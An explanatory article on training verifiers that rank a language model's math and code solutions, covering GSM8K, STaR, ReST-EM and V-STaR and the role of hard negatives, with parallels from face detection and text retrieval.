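# Training verifiers on a model's correct and incorrect solutions, and the value of hard negatives

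## What is a verifier, and how is it trained on a model's own solutions?

A verifier is a model that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. The solutions usually come from a language model, called the generator. The generator writes several attempts at a problem, the verifier scores each one, and the attempt with the highest score becomes the answer. This is useful because language models solve problems unreliably. They write a solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with no built-in way to go back and fix a mistake, so one early mistake can ruin everything after it. A new attempt at the same problem may well avoid the mistake, but it is then difficult to tell the good attempt from the bad ones. Researchers train verifiers to do this on the generator's own attempts, including the failed ones.

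*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) includes two model solutions to a grade-school word problem. Andy walks 50 metres from home to school, and later walks back home and then on to the market, covering 140 metres in all. The task is to find how far the market is from his house. One solution counts the school trip both ways, 2 × 50 = 100 metres, and subtracts that from 140 to get 40, which is right. The other subtracts only 50 and answers 90. The subtraction is correct, but 90 metres is the length of Andy's whole walk from school to the market by way of home, not the distance from his house to the market.

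A program can mark both solutions by comparing their final numbers with the answer key, so the solution ending in 40 is marked correct and the one ending in 90 incorrect. For programming problems, the program runs test cases instead. These marks are called outcome labels. An outcome label doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a muddled solution that happened to reach 40 would also be marked correct, making it a false positive. Researchers train a verifier using the solutions labeled correct as positives and those labeled incorrect as negatives.

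Two measures recur in this field. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled solution is correct, so it measures the generator alone. Best-of-k measures the generator and verifier together. It is the accuracy when the generator writes k solutions and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. Hosseini and colleagues give an example in which a verifier ranks ten solutions, and the correct ones are in places 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8. Pass@1 is 5/10, or 50%. There are 210 ways to draw four solutions from the ten, and best-of-4 is the fraction of those draws in which the top-ranked solution is correct. The solution in place 1 ranks highest in 84 draws, the one in place 3 in 35, place 4 in 20 and place 6 in 4. The one in place 8 never ranks highest, because only two solutions rank below it. Best-of-4 is therefore 143/210, or 68%.

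A perfect verifier would have reached 98% on the same ten solutions, since only 5 of the 210 draws contain no correct solution. This ceiling is called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) state in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that pass@k is equivalent to best-of-k accuracy with a perfect verifier.

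### The 2021 recipe

Later work builds on a method from OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems with written solutions, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. The obvious approach, fine-tuning GPT-3 (continuing the training of OpenAI's language model of the time) on the written solutions, worked poorly. By what the team called a naive extrapolation, fine-tuning alone would need a model with 10^16 parameters (adjustable weights) to solve 80% of the test problems, more than 50,000 times the 175 billion in the largest GPT-3.

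Their alternative runs as follows.

1. Fine-tune a generator on the training problems and their written solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data.
2. Sample 100 solutions from the generator for every training problem, with enough randomness that the attempts differ. For 7,500 problems this yields about 750,000 solutions.
3. Label each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer.
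4. Train a verifier on the labelled solutions for one epoch.
5. For each new problem, sample 100 candidates, score them all with the verifier and return the one with the highest score.

The verifier is itself a language model, and by default it starts as a copy of the generator. At every position in a text, a language model computes a number for each token in its vocabulary, ordinarily to predict the next token. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one token for judging correctness. The number for that token, after a learned shift and scaling, is the verifier's estimate of whether the solution is correct, and training moves this estimate towards the label. They also kept training the verifier to predict text with the other tokens, using an equal mix of written solutions and labelled samples. Verifiers trained on both tasks did better than those trained only to judge correctness. Cobbe and colleagues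 argue that a model with a better grasp of how solutions are written can better tell them apart.

Training stops after two epochs to keep the model's solutions varied, because a verifier can pick out a correct solution only if the model has sampled one. When the team fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs, the share of test problems it solved in one guess (pass@1) rose almost throughout, but the share it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. With repeated exposure to the same data, the model becomes overconfident and concentrates on fewer and fewer solutions, so eventually 100 samples contain only a handful of distinct guesses.

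Dang and colleagues found the same collapse in newer models. They sampled 100 solutions per GSM8K test problem from successive versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and found that longer fine-tuning concentrated most of the probability on a single line of reasoning for each problem. Averaging the weights of an early and a late version restored nearly all of the lost pass@k and also raised pass@1. Researchers disagree about how far the effect extends. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared models trained by reinforcement learning (training on a reward rather than on example solutions) with the models they started from, and found that gains in pass@1 generally came with gains in pass@k. This is evidence against collapse being a general result of reasoning training, but it doesn't contradict the 2021 result, because that generator was trained by plain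 fine-tuning on a small set of examples.

### What the first verifiers achieved

OpenAI reported that its system scored 55% on a sample of GSM8K problems, nearly twice the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3. A small group of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on the same sample. By 2025, GSM8K was easy enough that *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used fewer than half of its test problems, to keep easy ones from dominating the study. OpenAI's scores are now outdated, but the pattern of results has lasted, including several results that later researchers have had to explain or fix.

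In the main result, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model working alone, so Cobbe and colleagues equated the gain with a 30-fold increase in model size. This comparison doesn't account for the compute used to answer each problem, since the smaller system generated and scored 100 solutions per problem while the larger model generated one.

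With few training problems, verification was no better than fine-tuning, probably because the verifiers memorised answers. All 100 sampled solutions to the Andy problem are graded against the same answer, so a verifier can reduce its training error by learning that "40" is right and anything else is wrong, which doesn't help with a new problem. When there are few problems, a model learns this shortcut before it learns anything general about sound reasoning. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer problems than the 6-billion-parameter ones to outperform fine-tuning.

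Memorisation also affects where in a solution the verifier should give its score. Cobbe and colleagues compared verifiers that give a single score at the end with verifiers that score every token. Scoring every token is harder because the verifier must estimate from an unfinished solution whether it will turn out correct. The token-level verifiers learned more slowly, but they ended up ahead and were still improving when the end-only verifiers had begun to overfit. The team suspected that the extra predictions push the model to attend to the reasoning throughout the solution. However, the end-only verifiers reached about the same level when trained with dropout, a standard method that reduces overfitting by randomly disabling parts of a network during training.

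The verifier that Cobbe's team built gives a score after every token, but it is an outcome reward model (ORM), which learns only from outcome labels. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) defines an ORM as a model trained with the same label on every step of a solution, taken from the final answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns from a separate label for each step, so its training data also include where a failed solution first goes wrong. Human annotators supplied the step labels both in that study and in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023).

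Another comparison varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification stayed effective even when the verifier was far smaller than the generator. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier might rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than on checking the argument. Many current verifiers write out their reasoning before judging a solution. Even among these, Zhou and colleagues found that a strong verifier sometimes helped no more than a weak one, particularly when the generator was strong.

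For the 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. Each new candidate is another chance of a correct solution, but Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to the growing chance of finding a wrong solution that fools the verifier. They recovered some of the lost accuracy by letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer. Voting worked best with the top 3 to 5 out of 100 candidates, or about the top 30 out of 3,200.

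Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, have since worked out when such a reversal should happen. Best-of-n picks a correct solution only if the highest score among the correct candidates beats the highest score among the wrong ones. With two candidates the averages decide, and a second sample helps as long as correct solutions score higher on average. With very many candidates only the extremes count, and extremes depend on spread. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong solutions follow bell curves with means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. If the correct solutions have the higher mean but the wrong ones the wider spread, accuracy first rises and eventually sinks towards zero. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct score at roughly

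n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

The formula is very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the correct solutions' mean score is 1 higher and the wrong solutions' standard deviation is 0.3 larger, the turning point comes at about 260 candidates. If the standard deviation is only 0.2 larger, it comes at about 270,000. A verifier can score the typical wrong solution correctly and still fail because it rates a few wrong ones very highly. Yano and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data and on the scores of other reward models, so applying it to the 2021 curve is an inference, though a natural one.

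### Methods that keep only the correct solutions

In the 2021 recipe the generator learns nothing from its 750,000 attempts. Self-training methods use such attempts to improve the generator: they sample solutions, label them, fine-tune on the correct ones and, in most versions, repeat. One such cycle is a round. The incorrect solutions drop out, and the training objective makes plain how. In the notation of Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, training maximises the average of

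r(x, y) · log p(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to solution y for problem x, and r is the outcome label, 1 or 0. A wrong solution contributes zero. The model does not learn to avoid it; the solution might as well never have existed. Hosseini and colleagues, whose V-STaR trains a verifier on these failures, call the practice data-inefficient and name three methods that follow it.

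The earliest of them is *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". In each round the model writes one solution per problem, always choosing the most probable next token. STaR fine-tunes the original model on the solutions that reach the right answer, and the improved model starts the next round. The loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because failed attempts provide no training signal. STaR therefore adds a second try, called rationalization, in which the model gets the correct answer as a hint and writes a solution that leads to it. Successful solutions join the training set as though there had been no hint. This recovers some failed problems, but STaR still discards the failed solutions. On GSM8K, with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, accuracy reached 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them. The final training sets covered only 25.0%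 and 28.7% of the training problems, respectively.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. It uses a single round with many more samples. A fine-tuned model writes 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem. The team discards those with a wrong answer or a faulty calculation, then any correct ones that repeat a list of equations already in the set. For LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, an average of 53.3 solutions in 100 were correct but only 5.25 were distinct. Training on these raised test accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, and pooling distinct solutions from several models raised it to 49.3%. The 33-billion-parameter LLaMA got 88.7 in 100 right but produced only 2.78 distinct solutions per problem, and its accuracy did not improve. It had overfitted the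 training problems, so the diversity problem seen in 2021 now reduced the quality of the generator's own training data.

ReST-EM, the method of Singh and colleagues, goes back to using several rounds and samples multiple solutions per problem in each. Working with Google's PaLM 2 models, the team drew 32 solutions per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 on APPS, a set of programming tasks. They kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate. Each round starts fine-tuning from the original model. On MATH, three rounds gave a pass@1 of 41.9%, against 40.3% for one round with three times as many samples, so some of the benefit came from sampling from a better model and not just from drawing more samples. On APPS, the first round brought most of the gain and further rounds made the model worse, probably because it overfit to a training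 set about a third the size. On MATH, the fine-tuned model had a higher pass@k than the original at every k the team reported. But only about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH training problems ever yielded a correct solution. The remaining third, presumably the hardest, produced only incorrect solutions, which ReST-EM discards.

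## Why keep failed solutions, and why do the convincing ones teach most?

Self-training methods have a good reason to discard failures. Fine-tuning on a solution makes the generator more likely to write others like it, and nobody wants more solutions that put the market 90 metres from Andy's house. A verifier has a different job. It has to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and it can't learn that from correct ones alone, because a verifier trained only on positives could get a perfect training score by calling everything correct. Hosseini and colleagues argue that a model can learn from the discrepancies between right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and can pick up the error patterns that recur. (Some methods also train the generator on its failures, by making them less likely, but plain imitation has no use for them.)

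Failed solutions also require no extra generation, because the model has already written them by the time a program marks them wrong. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, LLaMA-7B generated about 350,000 incorrect solutions.

A generator produces the most failed solutions on the problems it rarely solves. Out of 16 attempts, one or two fail on a problem it solves 90% of the time, and about 14 fail on a problem it solves 10% of the time. The third of MATH problems that gave ReST-EM no training data would give a verifier only negatives, but a contrast needs a correct solution too. Hosseini and colleagues also count the written solutions in the training set as correct, so every problem with a written solution has at least one positive. However, if the positives for the hardest problems are all human-written and the negatives all machine-written, a verifier could lower its training error by recognising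 the style rather than judging correctness.

Perhaps the best reason to keep failures is that they resemble the mistakes the verifier will later have to catch. In use, the verifier judges solutions sampled from the generator, and the generator's failures on the training problems are the closest available match. The alternative is to insert errors into correct solutions, for example by changing a number. But a changed number usually no longer follows from the line before it, and a verifier can learn to look for that break. The generator's wrong answer to the Andy problem has no such break, since its arithmetic is right. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark that tests verifiers on recent olympiad problems, applies the same reasoning to testing. It uses solutions from leading models with no inserted errors, so that the test resembles what verifiers meet in practice.

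### Hard negatives are not the same as hard problems

A hard negative is an incorrect solution that the current verifier scores about as high as a correct one, or higher. Whether a solution is hard depends on the verifier. The solution ending in 90 is a hard negative for a verifier that only checks arithmetic, because it scores as high as the one ending in 40, but it is an easy negative for a verifier that tracks Andy's position. Training on a hard negative tends to turn it into an easy one, so fewer solutions in any collection of hard negatives remain hard as the verifier improves.

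Sampling more from hard problems, which the generator rarely solves, brings in more failures but not necessarily more convincing ones. A weak model attempting a competition problem may contradict itself or never reach an answer, and such failures are easy to reject. On a grade-school problem that it nearly always solves, a model can still misread one phrase and write a fluent but wrong solution. The representative hard negative in *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025), which deals with training generators, is similarly fluent, and its intermediate reasoning is largely correct.

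### Why easy negatives teach little

Verifiers often train on pairs, each made of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. Call their scores s⁺ and s⁻, and call the difference m = s⁺ − s⁻ the margin. A common choice of loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the pairwise logistic loss:

L = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is close to zero when the correct solution scores far higher than the incorrect one, and it grows steadily as the incorrect solution's score rises above the correct one's. V-STaR trains its verifier with a loss of this form.

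Training changes each parameter θ in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that parameter. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). By the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ = −σ(s⁻ − s⁺) · (∂s⁺/∂θ − ∂s⁻/∂θ)

The bracket gives the direction that raises the correct solution's score relative to the incorrect one's. The factor σ(s⁻ − s⁺) scales the pair's update in that direction and depends only on the margin between the two scores.

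| Margin (correct minus incorrect) | Verifier's current view of the pair | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| +4 | Correct solution scores far higher | 0.018 |
| 0 | No difference | 0.50 |
| −1 | Incorrect solution scores higher | 0.73 |

A pair with margin −1 therefore counts about 40 times as much as a pair with margin +4. If 5% of the pairs have a margin of −1 and the rest have a margin of +4, that 5% supplies about 68% of the total weight. Every pair takes roughly the same computing time, so about 95% of the computation goes into pairs that supply less than a third of the weight.

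The same result holds without pairs. If a verifier outputs a probability p that a single solution is correct and trains on the standard classification loss, an incorrect solution has a weight of p. One that the verifier rates at 2% has a weight of 0.02, and one that it rates at 95% has a weight of 0.95.

Even with a large weight, the update can be small if the two solutions are nearly identical, because the terms in the bracket largely cancel. What remains is still useful, since it comes from where the solutions differ, which is often where the error is. A more serious limitation is that the formula measures how far a pair moves the verifier, not whether the move improves it, so a pair with a wrong label moves it just as far.

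### How a few convincing failures spoil best-of-k

The gradient argument is about training, and a separate argument is about selection. Work by Yano and colleagues implies that best-of-k can fail because of a few wrong solutions with very high scores. A small example shows how few are enough.

Suppose 60% of a generator's samples are correct and the verifier scores them 0.9. Another 38% are wrong and score 0.1, and the remaining 2% are wrong but convincing and score 0.95. Judged on one solution at a time, this verifier is excellent, because a cutoff of 0.5 classifies 98% of the solutions correctly.

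Best-of-k returns a wrong answer in two cases. Either at least one of the k candidates is a convincing failure, or all k are easy failures. If h is the share of convincing failures and e the share of easy ones, the error rate is

1 − (1 − h)^k + e^k

| Candidates (k) | Error with 2% convincing failures | Error with 0.5% convincing failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | 4% |
| 16 | 28% | 8% |
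| 64 | 73% | 27% |

When 2% of candidates are convincing failures, the system does best with four candidates. With 26 or more, it does worse than submitting one random sample, which is wrong 40% of the time. With 64, it is wrong on 73% of problems, because a set that large usually contains at least one convincing failure.

The last column shows the effect of further training that turns three quarters of the convincing failures into easy ones. The verifier's accuracy on single solutions rises only from 98% to 99.5%, but the best-of-64 error falls from 73% to 27%. If training had instead lowered the easy failures' scores from 0.1 to 0.01, no selection would have changed. With about 100 candidates, however, even the improved verifier is again no better than a random draw.

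This deliberately simple example uses only three score values and treats all problems alike. Real scores are more spread out, and real problems differ from one another, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose the convincing failures are still 2% of all samples but occur on only a tenth of the problems, where they make up 20% of the samples. Best-of-64 then fails on nearly all of those problems and almost none of the others, so the overall error is about 10% instead of 73%. A misleading phrase in a problem could easily cause this clustering.

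Measured curves vary just as widely. Results with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier kept improving up to about 400 candidates, so its convincing failures must have been much rarer or more clustered than in the example. Hosseini and colleagues trained a verifier in the same style on GSM8K solutions, but it could not search effectively among more than four candidates.

### Hard negatives in face detection

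Searching for hard negatives is much older than language models. Sung and Poggio (1994), in *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, trained a program to decide whether a small square of an image, resized to 19 by 19 pixels, shows a face. Collecting faces was straightforward, but any square that doesn't show a face is a valid negative, and even a few pictures contain more of these than anyone could train on.

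Their solution was a loop they called a "boot-strap" strategy. They started with a small set of non-faces, trained the classifier, and ran it on random images. Whenever it mistook something for a face, they added that square to the negatives and trained again. They reasoned that such examples would steer the classifier away from its current mistakes. The final training set held 47,316 squares, of which 4,150 were faces. Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, in *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes*, used the same kind of loop for a neural network and valued it because nobody had to choose by hand a set of non-faces that represented everything a non-face could be.

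Later detectors for other objects faced the same imbalance. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) note in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* that a detector that slides a window over an image may see 100,000 background regions for every object. They also point out that for support vector machines, a classic type of classifier, one version of the loop provably ends at the same solution as training on every example. The usual loss for these machines is exactly zero for an example that the classifier gets right by a sufficient margin, so leaving such examples out doesn't change the solution. The logistic loss still gives easy examples a small weight, so for verifiers leaving them out is an approximation.

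Neural networks train in hundreds of thousands of small steps, so repeatedly stopping to search for new negatives slows training. Shrivastava and colleagues moved the search inside each step. Their detector computes the loss on roughly 4,000 candidate regions from two images, removes near-duplicates, and trains only on the 128 or so with the highest loss. With one of the two networks they tested, this raised mean average precision (the standard accuracy score for detectors) by 2.4 points over a rule of thumb that favoured background regions partly overlapping an object, and by 4.8 points over training without that rule.

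### Hard negatives in text retrieval

Text retrieval is a closer parallel to best-of-k, since a retrieval model scores many candidates and users look mainly at the top results. A dense retrieval model converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers, then scores each passage by how well its list matches the question's. Each training question comes with one or a few relevant passages, and the developer has to pick the negatives from millions of other passages.

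Random passages make poor negatives, as *Boosted Dense Retriever* (2021) explains, because the model can tell them from the relevant passage too easily. For example, a passage about tax law is easy to rule out when the question is about tendons. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) describes a simple remedy, which is to add a passage that shares many keywords with the question but doesn't contain the answer. Adding one such passage per question improved the results substantially, but adding a second didn't improve them further. Researchers later began using the retrieval model itself to find negatives. They train a model, collect the irrelevant passages that it ranks highly, train a new model on those and repeat until performance stops improving.

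Researchers disagree about why hard negatives help. *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020) argues that training converges faster because hard negatives produce much larger gradients than easy ones, whose gradients are tiny. *Optimizing Dense Retrieval Model Training with Hard Negatives* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2021) rejects convergence speed as the explanation and argues that random and hard negatives train the model towards different goals.

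If a question has one relevant passage, that passage's rank is 1 plus the number of irrelevant passages that score higher. If each of those higher-scoring passages counts as an error, training on random negatives minimises the total number of errors, and so the average rank. Moving a relevant passage from place 5,000 to place 4,000 therefore counts a thousand times as much as moving it from second place to first, though only the latter would matter to a user. In a model trained on random negatives, 0.2% of the questions accounted for 60% of all the errors. Training on the top K negatives caps the errors at K per question, so these few questions can no longer dominate the total.

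Zhan and colleagues then measured both kinds of error. The model trained on random negatives made 659 errors per question overall and 39.3 among the top 200. A model trained mostly on hard negatives made more errors overall, 1,128, but fewer among the top 200, 35.8. It also ranked the relevant passage better on the benchmark's main score. Faster convergence alone would not explain why the model trained on random negatives made fewer errors overall. The results fit the best-of-k example, in which a verifier can get better at judging the average failure without choosing better answers. The gradient argument still explains how hard negatives affect training, but that effect is useful because selection depends on the top of the ranking.

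The same experiments support defining hardness relative to the current model. Zhan and colleagues compared refreshing the negatives at every training step with refreshing them every 5,000 steps. With the less frequent refresh, the model soon ranked the old negatives very low, so they were no longer hard. Its performance fluctuated with each refresh and was worse than with random negatives most of the time. Refreshing at every step improved performance steadily.

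### When the hardest negatives are really positives

Searching for the highest-scoring negatives also turns up labelling errors, because relevant passages that nobody labelled will score highly too. MS MARCO, a set of real search questions with 8.8 million passages, has only 1.1 labelled relevant passages per question on average, and the usual practice is to treat the rest as irrelevant. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) checked the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 questions by hand and found that about 70% were relevant or nearly so. For a question about how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, the second-ranked "negative" explained that kilo means 1,000 and mega means 1,000,000, and included a worked conversion.

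Hard negatives helped Qu and colleagues' models only after the team filtered out the mislabelled ones. They scored each model by how high it ranked the first relevant passage, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Training without hard negatives gave 33.32, and adding the top-ranked passages as negatives cut this to 26.03. The team then had a slower, more accurate model read each question and passage together, and kept only the negatives that it also rated very unlikely to be relevant. Training with these raised the score to 36.38.

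The formula for the gradient weight explains why the damage is so large. A relevant passage marked as a negative scores about as high as the labelled one, so the margin is near zero and the weight is near 0.5, almost 28 times that of an easy negative. Training then lowers the passage's score when it should raise it. *SimANS* (2022) proposes a compromise, drawing negatives that rank close to the known relevant passage instead of those at the very top. *ARHN* (2026) still describes mislabelled negatives as a persistent source of noise.

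Labels are more reliable in mathematics and programming, because a program checks every solution and nobody has to assume that an unlabelled one is wrong. Some labels are still wrong, and correct solutions mislabelled as failures will tend to be concentrated among the apparent hard negatives.

### When would easy negatives be enough?

At the start of training, nearly any incorrect solution is useful, because the verifier gives correct and incorrect solutions similar scores and every pair has a weight of about 0.5. Hard negatives only become a separate group once the verifier has learned to reject the other incorrect solutions.

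Easy negatives can also be nearly enough when simple features separate the classes. In *Training deformable part models with decorrelated features*, Girshick and Malik (2013) cite a pedestrian detector whose developers used no hard negatives, only the average background and how its features vary together. It reached an average precision of 75%, against 80% for a detector trained with hard negatives. Girshick and Malik also found that searching 64 images for hard negatives, instead of the customary 1,218, was enough to reach 76.2%. On a more varied set of objects, their own detector without hard negatives scored 18.0%, compared with 34.5% for the standard method. They trace that gap partly to other differences in training, so not all of it is due to hard negatives. When they used the method without hard negatives to set up the detector, one final stage of training with hard negatives closed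 the gap.

How much a verifier can gain from learning about convincing failures also depends on the number of candidates. In the best-of-k example, a system that draws two candidates is wrong on 18.4% of problems. On 16%, both candidates are wrong and no verifier could help, so recognizing every convincing failure would gain only 2.4 percentage points. With 64 candidates, practically all of the 73% error comes from the verifier choosing a wrong candidate when a correct one is available. Zhan and colleagues prove a related result for retrieval. If the best model for the top K already has no more than K irrelevant passages above any relevant one, it is also the best model for the total error count, so the choice between random and hard negatives makes no difference to the optimum.

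Dropping the easy negatives altogether is risky, however. Zhan and colleagues tested a model trained on a fixed set of keyword-matched negatives. It made 2,432 errors per question overall, nearly four times as many as the model trained on random passages, and it also did worse within the top 200. When a model no longer sees easy negatives, training no longer penalizes it for scoring them highly. Their own method therefore mixes in random passages, with a small weight.

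Retrieval and verification differ most in the size of the pool that negatives come from. A retrieval developer picks a handful of negatives from millions of passages, nearly all of them obviously irrelevant. A verifier's negatives are a few dozen attempts at the same problem by the same generator, so even a random one is on topic and fluently written. Developers can often train a verifier on all of them and let the loss give the convincing ones more weight. If 2% of samples are convincing failures, 16 samples for each of 7,500 problems already include about 2,400 of them without any search.

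This no longer holds when convincing failures are very rare and the search at test time covers very many candidates. If only one sample in 10,000 is a convincing failure, the same 120,000 training samples contain about 12, which is probably too few to learn from. But a search over 3,200 candidates, the largest number for which Cobbe and colleagues tuned their voting scheme, would include at least one convincing failure on about 27% of problems.

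## How does V-STaR turn failed solutions into a verifier?

V-STaR combines the two approaches described so far. Its generator learns from correct solutions over several rounds, as in STaR and ReST-EM, but it also uses the incorrect solutions that those methods discard to help train a verifier. Hosseini and colleagues maintain two datasets that grow with each round, one of correct solutions for the generator and one of all solutions for the verifier.

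1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model, the base model, on the training problems and their written solutions. Call the result G_SFT, for "supervised fine-tuning".
2. Put the written solutions into both datasets, marked correct.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the generator dataset.
4. Sample 16 solutions to every training problem from this generator.
5. Label each solution by its final answer or by running test cases.
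6. Add the correct solutions to the generator dataset, and all the solutions with their labels to the verifier dataset.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for three rounds in total.
8. Fine-tune the base model on the full generator dataset to get the final generator.
9. Pair correct with incorrect solutions from the verifier dataset, and train a copy of G_SFT on the pairs to get the verifier.

For programming problems the first round differs slightly, because the samples come from the base model with three worked examples in its prompt.

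V-STaR's three rounds of 16 samples make 48 solutions per problem, or about 360,000 for the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, roughly half as many as Cobbe and colleagues sampled in 2021. More importantly, they sampled all of their solutions from one generator, while V-STaR samples from a series of improving generators, which should make the later failures more convincing.

Every round retrains the generator from the base model, so a generator doesn't directly inherit its predecessor's overfitting. The verifier plays no part in the rounds, and one training run at the end is enough. (The team also tried using verifiers during the rounds to choose which correct solutions to keep, but this brought no substantial gain.)

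### Pairing correct and incorrect solutions

V-STaR trains its verifier with direct preference optimization (DPO), which developers mostly use to fit chatbots to human preferences. DPO learns from pairs of texts, one preferred and one dispreferred. V-STaR pairs a correct solution, as the preferred text, with an incorrect solution to the same problem.

Any correct solution can pair with any incorrect one. If c of the 16 samples are correct, adding the written solution gives c + 1 correct solutions, so there are (c + 1) × (16 − c) possible pairs.

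| Correct samples out of 16 | Positives × negatives | Possible pairs | Pairs containing each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 16 | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 9 × 8 | 72 | 9 |
| 12 | 13 × 4 | 52 | 13 |
| 15 | 16 × 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | 17 × 0 | 0 | none |

If training uses all the pairs, problems the generator solves about half the time contribute the most pairs. The last column matters more for hard negatives. A lone failure on a problem the generator nearly always solves appears in 16 pairs, while a failure on a problem it never solves appears in only one. Pairing therefore gives extra weight to mistakes on problems within the generator's ability, which are more likely to be fluent and convincing than failed attempts at problems far beyond it. Pairing also limits the influence of never-solved problems, where the only correct solution is human-written and the verifier could learn to recognise style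 instead of correctness.

The number of possible pairs grows quickly with each round. A problem with 36 correct samples out of 48 allows 37 × 12 = 444 pairs, some of which match an incorrect solution from the first round with a correct one from the third.

A problem that the generator always solves yields no pairs. An ORM could still use the correct solutions as positives, because it trains on one solution at a time.

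### The DPO loss

The verifier minimises the average, over all pairs, of

−log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ), where r̂(x, y) = β · log [ V(y | x) / G_SFT(y | x) ]

The symbols have the following meanings.

- x is a problem, y⁺ a correct solution to it and y⁻ an incorrect one.
- V(y | x) is the probability that the verifier, as a language model, would write solution y for problem x. It is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in y.
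- G_SFT(y | x) is the same probability under the fine-tuned model from step 1. This model stays fixed during training and acts as the reference.
- r̂(x, y) is the score that the loss trains, often called the implicit reward. It is positive if the verifier gives y a higher probability than the reference does, and negative if it gives y a lower one.
- β is a positive constant. With a large β, a small departure from the reference is enough to produce a given difference in scores, so the verifier stays closer to the reference.
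- σ is the logistic function, as before.

This is the pairwise logistic loss from the previous section with r̂ as the score, so the same gradient weights apply. The verifier starts as a copy of the reference, so initially every r̂ is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that DPO fits a reward model, even though it looks like a way to train a model to write, and that people often misunderstand this. Hosseini and colleagues use DPO for the reward model. They argue that its single loss can replace the two in the 2021 recipe, because comparing the pair replaces the correct/incorrect classification and staying close to the reference model replaces the text-prediction task.

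The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so training can succeed without making correct solutions more probable. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that when DPO starts from a model already fine-tuned on the preferred texts, we should expect the probability of those texts to fall, and the probability of the dispreferred texts to fall further. A drop shared by all candidates doesn't change their ranking, but it helps explain why V-STaR's verifier soon gets worse at writing solutions.

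Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a language model can judge solutions by their probability, using the score r̂, without being able to write good ones. A verifier can separate all correct solutions from all incorrect ones by a margin δ even if its chance of writing a correct solution is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference model's, so if the reference model almost never writes a correct solution, the verifier may almost never write one either.

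They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with this kind of loss distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, but never produced a valid route itself.

### Ranking by likelihood instead of the trained score

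When V-STaR ranks candidates for a new problem, it doesn't use r̂. It uses the plain likelihood V(y | x). Taking logarithms and rearranging the definition of r̂ shows how the two differ:

log V(y | x) = r̂(x, y) / β + log G_SFT(y | x)

When solutions are ranked by likelihood, one can rank first either because training on the pairs raised its score or because the reference model, G_SFT, was already likely to write it.

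The two rankings can differ. Suppose that for the Andy problem G_SFT gives the wrong solution a log-probability of −15 and the correct one −25. After training with β = 0.1, the verifier gives the wrong solution −18 and the correct one −22. The correct solution has gained 3 and the wrong one has lost 3, so their r̂ scores are 0.3 and −0.3. The correct solution therefore ranks higher by r̂, but the wrong one still ranks higher by likelihood, since −18 is higher than −22.

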